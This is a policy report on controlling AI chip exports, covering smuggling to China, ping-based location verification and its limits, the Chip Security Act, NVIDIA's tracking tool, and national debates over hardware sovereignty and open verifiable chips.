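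The US Justice Department announced one of the larger prosecutions in December 2025. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had replaced NVIDIA's labels on chips in American warehouses with those of an invented company. At the price in the Russian deal, $160 million would buy about 4,300 chips, or roughly 1% of the estimate for the two years.

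NVIDIA now accepts that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, though such a system can still be smuggled in a shipping container. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", and he blamed leaks along a vast and complicated supply chain. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), which quotes both statements, argues that the company grew rich by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't indicate how much.

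### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Location verification means checking where a chip is after someone has sold it. The method with the most support times how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back, which engineers call a ping. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that this probably requires no new hardware. The chip needs a secret key and a network connection, and recent accelerators have both. A check would work much like an attestation exchange with a clock added:

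1. The operator of the system places trusted servers, called landmarks, at known sites. It also keeps a register of each chip's identity and intended location.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance and draws a circle of that radius around itself.
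6. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all the circles, and the operator compares that area with the register.

At the speed of light in fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. The table gives the shortest possible reply times to a landmark in Singapore, with approximate straight-line distances.

| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
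|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,420 km | 14.2 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing, China | 4,500 km | 45 ms |

A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Shenzhen. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer in its place, the computer can reply almost at once, but it cannot produce the chip's signature. It has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds for the answer.

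A chip's owner can slow its replies to a location check but cannot remove the delay caused by distance. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because one that takes 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen or from a chip in Johor Bahru on a congested network. Honest owners can use the system to show that their chips have not been smuggled, but proving that a chip was smuggled requires further investigation.

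Real replies are slower than the table suggests, because cables do not run straight, routers take time and the chip needs a moment to sign. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. This hardly matters in Singapore, but Seoul is only about 360 kilometres from the Chinese border city of Dandong. A landmark in Seoul would have to receive a reply within 3.6 milliseconds to rule Dandong out, so the operator would have to put landmarks very close to Korean data centres. IAPS puts the precision at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and the circumstances.

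A rich smuggler could also try to speed up the signal. IAPS warns about dark fibre, private cable that avoids the congestion of the public internet. This would defeat a system that judges distance from typical internet delays, but not one that relies only on the maximum speed of light in fibre. Radio travels about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious operator might allow 150 kilometres per millisecond instead of 100. A 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, which still excludes Shenzhen.

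All of this assumes that nobody can copy the key out of the chip. If someone did, the small computer left in Singapore could sign as if it were the chip in Shenzhen. For that reason, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by its physical quirks.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The fullest assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared five groups of methods, including geolocation, which has three main types. They say a good method is verifiable, accurate, secure against cheating and repeatable.

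| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data centre | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts hardware to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | The chip works out its position from satellites | No |
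| Geolocation by network | The system infers the position from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | Yes |

All the methods that failed were too easy to cheat, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. GPS can locate a device to within about 3 metres, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and a data centre's roof may block the real one. Pings are far less precise, but they make it very difficult to pass off a distant chip as a near one.

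CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how much each would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspection did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, since one landmark can ping many chips while an inspector has to travel. These are simulations, not trials, but the result is hard to dismiss because it holds across so many assumptions. CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads.

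CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But IAPS was pricing a narrower task, showing that chips are not in restricted countries. CSET's system also needs inspectors and an organisation that keeps track of every chip's intended location, both of which add to the cost.

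The difference matters less than it may seem. At the price in the Russian deal, $1 million would buy about 27 chips. Even $100 million would buy only about 2,700, or 0.6% of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. The number of chips the system would stop is more uncertain. CSET expects it to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

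CSET also wants a single body to know where every chip should be and to report when one is somewhere else. A chip may change hands several times, and if each owner has to report the chip's location, one dishonest sale can leave nobody responsible for reporting it. The single body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. An outside organisation certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, because a designer that ran them would have a conflict of interest in looking for wrongdoing among its own customers.

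The register would need updating at every resale. CNAS (2025) had already suggested that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. These notices would help inspectors even without pings, but only honest sellers would file them.

### What a location check cannot show

A location check does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese developer can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and they will pass every ping because they have never moved. In his opening statement on 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote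 access, but enforcing them means checking customers' identities, which pings cannot do. If location checks make smuggling harder, some of the demand will probably move to rented chips.

The system also cannot tell neighbouring buildings apart. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres). That is usually enough to identify a country, but it would not reveal that someone had moved a rack from an approved data centre to a forbidden company across the street.

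A smuggler may disconnect a chip from the internet so that it stops reporting. The system's operator then has to treat missing reports as suspicious, although chips also stop reporting when they break, sit in a warehouse or lose their connection. Suppose a system tracks a million chips, of which 1,000 have been smuggled and disconnected, and 1% of the others have stopped reporting for innocent reasons. Only about one in eleven of the roughly 11,000 chips that aren't reporting is smuggled. Inspectors can improve these odds by looking for patterns, because smugglers tend to move whole servers. If 800 chips that one reseller sold in the same month all stopped reporting together, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

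The exporting state's own sales also weaken the case for tracking chips. The United States now licenses some H200 shipments to China. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese AI companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term. An expensive search for smuggled H200s makes little sense if the government is willing to license sales of the same chip to the same companies. The argument for tracking is much stronger for Blackwell and later chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy.

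### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location verification a legal duty. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first version would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted, tampered with or misused a chip.

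The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a mechanism for every covered chip that is exported. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination, but only as far as is practicable and with techniques feasible at enactment. A year seems long enough, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a range of methods that could be in place in about that time. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch.

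The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which need not rely on pings. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the buyer's site. This is close to CSET's advice to let companies try different methods before BIS settles on one. But CSET would accept only methods that meet its four criteria, while Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists companies' own declarations among the options, and a smuggler could sign a false one.

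Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, makes a sensible practical point about a similar weakness in the audits in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. An owner who can predict a "periodic" audit can bring the chips back for the day, so inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice. The Texas case suggests another gap, because the duty applies to chips that go abroad, and someone who buys chips in the United States to smuggle them out will not add a tracking mechanism first. The law would help in such cases only if designers put the same firmware into the chips they sell at home.

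The chip industry mainly objects that the technology does not yet work well enough. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

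Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would not be enough. But CSET's finding that a ping system is feasible supports him, as does NVIDIA's existing tool, which does part of the job. The stronger half of the association's objection is "untested". CSET also wants a testing period and thinks the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

The Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers considered attaching to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott approved attaching the three bills on 3 December, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no other lawmaker still had to approve the move. The best known of the three would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's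 text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would tighten China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it within days. Until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it, the duty to verify location is a proposal that negotiators can still change or drop.

### Company policy and legal duty

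In December 2025, without waiting for the law, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their accelerators across data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool. The company said its aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool combines server data with measured communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and customers can use the results in BIS audits.

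Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only with Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, so it offers weaker evidence about the many H100s and H200s already in use, even though those chips can also sign reports about themselves.

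The requirement also misses some of the most likely smugglers. It applies to neoclouds, but the smuggling routes Kondi describes include universities and intermediaries. A reseller that diverts a server on its way to a customer will never install the tool. A front company that buys second-hand may also avoid having to prove where its chips are, even though an honest neocloud in Malaysia will have to.

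A company policy has the advantage that NVIDIA can introduce it without waiting for Congress, correct it when it goes wrong and enforce it by refusing to sell. Neoclouds cannot easily do without NVIDIA's chips, so the threat of losing them may be more effective than a fine. NVIDIA has also promised to keep checking deliveries at customers' sites and to apply the Commerce Department's remote-access rules worldwide. It will appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board.

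But NVIDIA can withdraw the policy as easily as it introduced it, and it has a financial reason to enforce it leniently. It loses sales when it cuts off a customer, while the public bears the harm from a smuggled chip. Tracking also deprives the company of an excuse, because a designer that does not track its chips can say it had no idea where they went. At the hearing, Scott asked whether companies like NVIDIA could be entrusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". NVIDIA's change of position between May 2025 and December 2026 suggests that they cannot, because its tracking requirement came only after lawmakers had begun to press for one.

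A legal duty would bind NVIDIA's competitors too, so a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one. It would also let BIS decide what counts as adequate evidence and punish those who failed to provide it. Congress would impose the duty, but chip companies would have to build the system for locating chips and would probably pass the cost on to their buyers. Most of those buyers have never smuggled anything, and many are in countries whose voters have no say in American law.

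Foreign buyers might get easier access to chips in return, as IAPS suggests that reliable location checks could reduce the need for export bans and licences that apply to whole countries. The hospital's replacement server had to wait for an American licence. If the cloud provider's existing chips had answered every ping from the right place for two years, BIS might let it import spares without asking each time. The provider would have to let an American agency, or an organisation the agency had certified, check on any day where its machines were.

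## The view that a state should not depend on hardware others control

A government that values its freedom of action could object to that bargain even if every location check went smoothly. The hospital would get its spare server sooner, but still only with an American agency's approval.

People who hold this view worry that foreign governments and companies have power over a state even when nothing is wrong with its chips. The exporting state can refuse a licence, impose sanctions or order a company under its jurisdiction to stop serving a customer. A chipmaker can withhold updates, perhaps because its government told it to. Better security does not help, and secure boot even increases the dependence, since only the chipmaker can sign firmware. The law offers little help either, since a state that refuses a licence under its own rules has usually not broken any contract with, for example,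 a hospital that relies on the chips.

The exporting state may not need to use its control over the hardware. A government that expects to lose its AI services in a dispute may give way on trade or defence beforehand, so outsiders would never see an outage.

In June 2026 the European Commission presented a package of laws on "technological sovereignty". The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe could not afford to "depend on others for the technologies that keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

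Nine days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. A hospital that relied on either model would have lost it overnight, even if all the hospital's servers were working. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that European users had no notice and no recourse. The department did not publish the order's legal basis, and Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. By November the company had a newer version of Fable on general release. The order concerned models, but the same department also licenses chip exports.

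### Four kinds of dependence

A state can depend on others for its AI hardware in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Dependence | How another state could use it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Refuse licences for new chips and spare parts | Domestic production, suppliers in several countries, stockpiles |
| Maintenance and updates | Stop the maker from sending firmware fixes or supporting attestation | The ability to repair and sign firmware locally, local copies of reference values |
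| Legal jurisdiction over the operator | Order the operator to hand over data or cut off a customer | An operator under domestic ownership and control |
| Physical location | Seize the machines or switch off their power | Data centres at home |

Suppose a European government builds a data centre near its capital and fills it with NVIDIA accelerators. If an American cloud provider runs it, American authorities can still demand the data, because the US CLOUD Act covers data held by companies under US control wherever they store it. A European operator would largely remove that problem, but new accelerators would still need an American licence, and only NVIDIA could fix their firmware.

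The four kinds of pressure also work at different speeds. An order to an operator can stop a service the same day, as the Anthropic case showed. Withholding updates causes damage over months, as intruders find flaws that nobody can repair. A ban on new chips may take years to hurt, because installed accelerators keep running until they break or become outdated. A government with limited money therefore has good reason to deal with the operator first, even though chip factories attract more attention.

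Dependence on updates is probably the hardest kind of dependence for a state to remove without making its own chips. A state could ask NVIDIA to deposit its source code and signing keys with a trusted third party, who would release them if support stopped. But anyone who obtained those keys could sign malicious firmware for every customer, so NVIDIA would have a strong security reason to refuse.

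### China's domestic chips and their cost in capacity

China has gone furthest towards replacing foreign accelerators. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. A few months earlier, Chinese regulators had publicly questioned NVIDIA about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

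Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what domestic chips can deliver. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation.

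Together, these chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 NVIDIA H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

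Cottier and Bye estimate that one NVIDIA B200 or B300 accelerator is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so some 32,000 of them could do the work of Horinger's 113,000 Ascends. The Ascends also need more electricity for the same work. Horinger gets the equivalent of about 480 H100s from each megawatt that its computing equipment uses, while a GB300 rack at full power provides nearly 1,270 per megawatt. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because Horinger's figure includes other equipment, such as storage. China can tolerate this inefficiency because it has abundant energy, but a country with expensive electricity would find the approach harder to copy.

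Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as NVIDIA, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's. By then, the weaker performance of each chip would increasingly hold Huawei back.

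US export controls cause part of this shortfall by keeping Huawei from the best factories and memory. But China could reduce the shortfall by importing more of the chips it is allowed to buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes such sales, estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This estimate is a strong argument for American controls, but it also suggests how much computing power China gives up if it refuses the chips.

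Poor software is another drawback of switching to domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

Many Chinese developers already rent foreign chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign clouds at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity at Horinger, and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A ban on foreign chips in state-backed data centres may therefore protect public services while private developers become more dependent on foreign hardware. The machines they rent are subject to other countries' laws and within reach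 of the American rules on remote access.

### The European Union's rules for sovereign cloud services

The European Union has started with cloud operators. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal in the June package, reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

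The proposal would sort cloud services for the public sector into four assurance levels. Nearly all services would have to meet Level 1, and governments would assess which activities need more protection. The table includes the Commission's working assumptions about public-sector workloads, as reported by Mondaq. The Level 3 figure is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Level | Main requirements | Expected share | Could an American provider qualify? |
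|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, and safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | About 20% | Perhaps, if it separates its European business |
| 3 | Control from within the EU or from a country the Commission has approved, with EU citizens as staff | About 9% | Probably only through a joint venture with a European partner |
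| 4 | Control from within the EU without exceptions, including control over software | About 1% | No |

The Commission could approve a foreign country for Level 3 only if it found, among other things, that the country's government cannot force a cloud provider to degrade or interrupt a service. The United States would struggle to meet that condition after the order to Anthropic.

These levels deal well with location and jurisdiction, and they begin to address updates. From Level 2, a provider must block remote features through which foreign software could disrupt its systems. At Levels 2 and 3, the provider also needs a plan to replace foreign software if the supplier fails or a foreign state restricts it.

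The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) exclude hardware from the criteria for cloud sovereignty, so the origin of a provider's chips would not keep it out of Level 4, the most sovereign level. A European company could offer a Level 4 service that runs on American accelerators.

Firmware might still be a problem. Level 4 rules out foreign control over software maintenance and security fixes, and the proposal uses the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of software, which covers computer code in general. On a strict reading, a service that runs on NVIDIA's firmware could not qualify, so very few AI services would reach Level 4. If lawmakers do not intend that result, they should exempt firmware openly and accept the remaining risk.

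The proposed EU Cloud and AI Development Act would only mildly encourage the use of European hardware. Public buyers would have to give some weight to a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry, including its use of hardware designed or made in Europe. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the maximum suggested in the proposal's preamble for all such contributions together is 15 points out of 120.

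Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents a technology industry association's view that the proposal is unfair to foreign companies. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the Act will probably preserve the status quo. The Commission assumes that about 90% of workloads would fall into levels that American companies can at least try to meet, which supports Irion's view. According to Mondaq, adoption is unlikely before 2027, and most of the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

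### Europe's chips and gigafactories

Two other proposals address the hardware itself. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the original 2023 Chips Act focused too much on building very large factories and neglected advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry. The revision tries to correct this. It would also limit the wait for permits to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists a target of €120 billion in additional semiconductor investment, most of which the Commission does not have but hopes to attract.

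The second proposal would revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act to restrict suppliers from countries that the Commission considers a security concern. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* describes measures that range from excluding these suppliers from certification to banning the purchase or use of their products. The debate began with 5G networks, where Huawei was the best-known supplier. If the EU applied the restrictions to Huawei's accelerators, it would lose the main source of such chips outside the United States and could become more dependent on American suppliers.

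Europe plans to buy a great deal of computing power for AI gigafactories, which the Commission has described as computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported that von der Leyen planned seven of them, at a cost of about €30 billion. A gigafactory using NVIDIA B300s would have about three times Horinger's present capacity. No European company makes a comparable accelerator in large numbers, so most of the chips will probably be American. Europe would gain capacity quickly but still depend on others for supplies and updates, whereas China accepts less capacity in order to use chips that Washington cannot withhold.

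### American terms for the United Arab Emirates and India

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to accept American conditions in return for large supplies of AI hardware. In May 2025 the Emirati and US governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and the US Commerce Department said American companies would operate its data centres. In November 2025 the department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 accelerators, on condition that it meet strict security and reporting requirements.

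By Cottier and Bye's conversion, those accelerators would equal about 87,500 H100s. A single American authorisation offered one Emirati company slightly more computing power than the pair estimate for Huawei's whole site at Horinger. In return, the UAE accepted continuing American influence over supplies, updates and, for much of the campus, the operator. It gained machines on its own territory, although the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres showed that they were not necessarily safe there.

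India's experience shows how quickly access to foreign chips can change. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited India, like most countries, to roughly 50,000 advanced accelerators through 2027, with exceptions for some approved companies. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. The United States made both decisions, and an Indian company planning a large data centre that spring could not have known how many chips it would be able to import.

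Private companies can add conditions too. NVIDIA's new tracking requirement covers Indian and Emirati neoclouds as well as European ones.

### How much independence a state can achieve

Sceptics point out that almost no state can be fully independent. Even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and China still has a severe chip shortage after years of heavy spending. A small state that tried to make everything itself would probably get worse AI services at a high cost. If a hospital's model ran on a scarce domestic chip, radiologists might wait longer for results every day for the sake of protection against an embargo that might never come.

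Many supporters of independence accept this. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) quotes a Commission definition of digital sovereignty that includes "remaining open and connected to global networks". These supporters want enough independence to refuse a demand, and they propose cheaper ways to get it.

A state can diversify its suppliers, but the number of countries they come from matters more than the number of brands. Mixing accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD and Google gives it very little protection from the US Commerce Department, whose rules apply to all three.

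A stockpile of chips gives a government time. If a state runs 10,000 accelerators for essential services and 5% of them fail beyond repair each year, a reserve of 1,000 would last two years, which may be long enough to settle a dispute or adapt the software to another chip. At the roughly $37,500 per chip that buyers paid in the Russian smuggling case, the reserve would cost $37.5 million, much less than a chip factory. But stored chips become outdated (one B300 now does the work of two and a half H100s), and a stockpile does not provide missing firmware updates.

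States can also pool their capacity. The Cloud and AI Development Act would create a voluntary EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could share computing services that run on hardware they own, charging each other no more than their costs. A small country that lost its only data centre could then use its neighbours' capacity. This would help much less if the United States cut off supplies to the whole Union, because the neighbours' machines would contain the same American chips and no member would have spares to lend.

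Pooling may be more valuable in negotiations, because an exporter would be more reluctant to lose 27 countries than one small customer. Another objection to independence is that mutual dependence can restrain both sides. The American restriction on the H20 cost NVIDIA billions of dollars, and the most advanced chip factories cannot work without machines from the Dutch company ASML. If Europe no longer needed American chips, Washington would have less reason to consider European interests, and each side could do more harm to the other while suffering less itself.

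The restraint is real but unreliable. The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic even though the order deprived an American company of its customers at home and abroad. Mutual dependence also protects only countries that have something to withhold. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has its memory makers, but most countries have nothing comparable and would probably do better to invest in a stockpile and a domestic operator than to hope for restraint.

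### Why domestic hardware can still be insecure

A domestic chip can have the same flaws as an imported one. It may have more, because a new design has fewer users to find its faults, and the bugs in the software for Chinese accelerators point to that risk. A server assembled in Europe could contain the same AMI controller firmware that attackers exploited in 2025. The Commission says in its explanation of the Cloud and AI Development Act that work on cloud certification showed the need to distinguish cybersecurity from sovereignty. Level 4 requires a high-grade security certificate as well as European control.

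A supporter of independence would reply that a state with its own chipmaker can at least order a repair. That is an advantage over waiting for NVIDIA, but the government could also order the chipmaker to add a backdoor, so citizens who distrust their own intelligence services may be no safer with a national chip.

A state that achieves independence by selling its own chips abroad gives its foreign customers the same reason to want independence from it. If the UAE replaced its NVIDIA accelerators with Huawei's, for example, it would escape the US Commerce Department's control but depend on China for spare parts and firmware.

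## The view that hardware should be open to checking by all sides

A government that distrusts both American and Chinese chips gains little by switching from one to the other. Assigning responsibility to the operator, the chipmaker or the AI developer also helps little, because that responsibility depends on courts or regulators that can punish false statements, and rival states have no such authority above them.

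If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of their training runs, neither would accept NVIDIA, Huawei or the other's regulator to verify compliance, and an inspector with full access might copy the other side's methods. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that every major power trusts. They propose hardware that could verify compliance instead, and that each side can check without relying on its maker.

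Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

### Open roots of trust

Every attestation depends on the chip's root of trust, so that is a sensible part to open first. Two projects publish their designs.

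OpenTitan is a separate security chip that Google developed with outside partners and that the non-profit lowRISC maintains. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were on sale. Google expected to start using OpenTitan in its data centres later that year. According to OpenTitan, the chip company Rivos had a second version of the design working in silicon by October 2025.

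Anyone may study the OpenTitan design, test it or have another factory make it. A buyer can also take control of firmware updates, which NVIDIA does not allow on its accelerators. If the management controller in the hospital's server had been equally open, the cloud provider could have repaired the flaw without waiting for the firmware company. But an open design would not have stopped the provider from leaving an available fix uninstalled for a month.

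Caliptra is a block of circuits that designers build into a larger chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open hardware group that hosts it, publishes Caliptra's logic design and firmware for anyone to use. According to the specification, Google, Microsoft and AMD are committed to putting Caliptra in their own server chips, but this is not evidence that they have done so. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, claims broad adoption but names no product.

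Caliptra has about 1.64 million logic gates, or perhaps 7 million transistors. A block of that size would make up less than 0.01 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The block could report which firmware the accelerator had loaded, but outsiders would still be unable to inspect the rest of the accelerator.

### Checking that a finished chip matches its design

A user of open-source software can often build the program from the published code and compare its hash with that of the supplied copy, but nobody can check a chip this way. Caliptra's published files describe its logic. The chip company and the foundry still have to turn that logic into a physical layout, add analogue parts and load the secret keys, all of which CHIPS Alliance leaves outside its specification. A dishonest factory could add a circuit during these steps, or keep copies of secrets that might help it forge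 a chip's signature.

Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing the images with the design. The chance of catching an alteration depends on the share of chips that have it. If a foundry has altered a whole production run, one sample is enough, provided inspectors recognise the change. If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of picking an altered one. If only 10 in 100,000 are altered, 300 samples give a 3% chance.

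Sampling is therefore useful against a compromised foundry, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. It is much less useful against someone who swaps a few chips on their way to a particular data centre. Thorough scanning destroys the chip, so inspectors never examine the ones that go into service. They might also overlook a very small change, such as one meant to make a circuit wear out early.

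Buyers could also use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits they configure after manufacture. Their regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot, and a foundry that does not know the final configuration has trouble planning a useful backdoor. Another option is to get processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority's answer. One dishonest manufacturer could not then falsify a result, though Petrie and Aarne warn that it might be able to sabotage the machine more easily. If all three manufacturers used the same published design, their processors would also share its mistakes.

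Independent laboratories can test how well a chip resists attack. In Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, researchers in Germany exposed production chips, disturbed them with lasers and tried to extract keys from the signals they leaked. The test tools are public, so a laboratory in another country could repeat the work. However, the researchers do not report comparing the silicon with the published design, and a chip that resists outside attackers well could still contain its maker's backdoor.

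### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An open root of trust can show what firmware a chip loaded, but a treaty would also need to cover what the chip did afterwards. In work for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would add a second processor to check this later activity.

This "guarantee processor" would be small, and its design would be public. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, it sits where data enters and leaves the accelerator, probably on the network card. From there it can detect which accelerators are working together and encrypt the data they exchange. It can also check work against agreed rules and sign a statement of the result, or go further and block work that breaks the rules.

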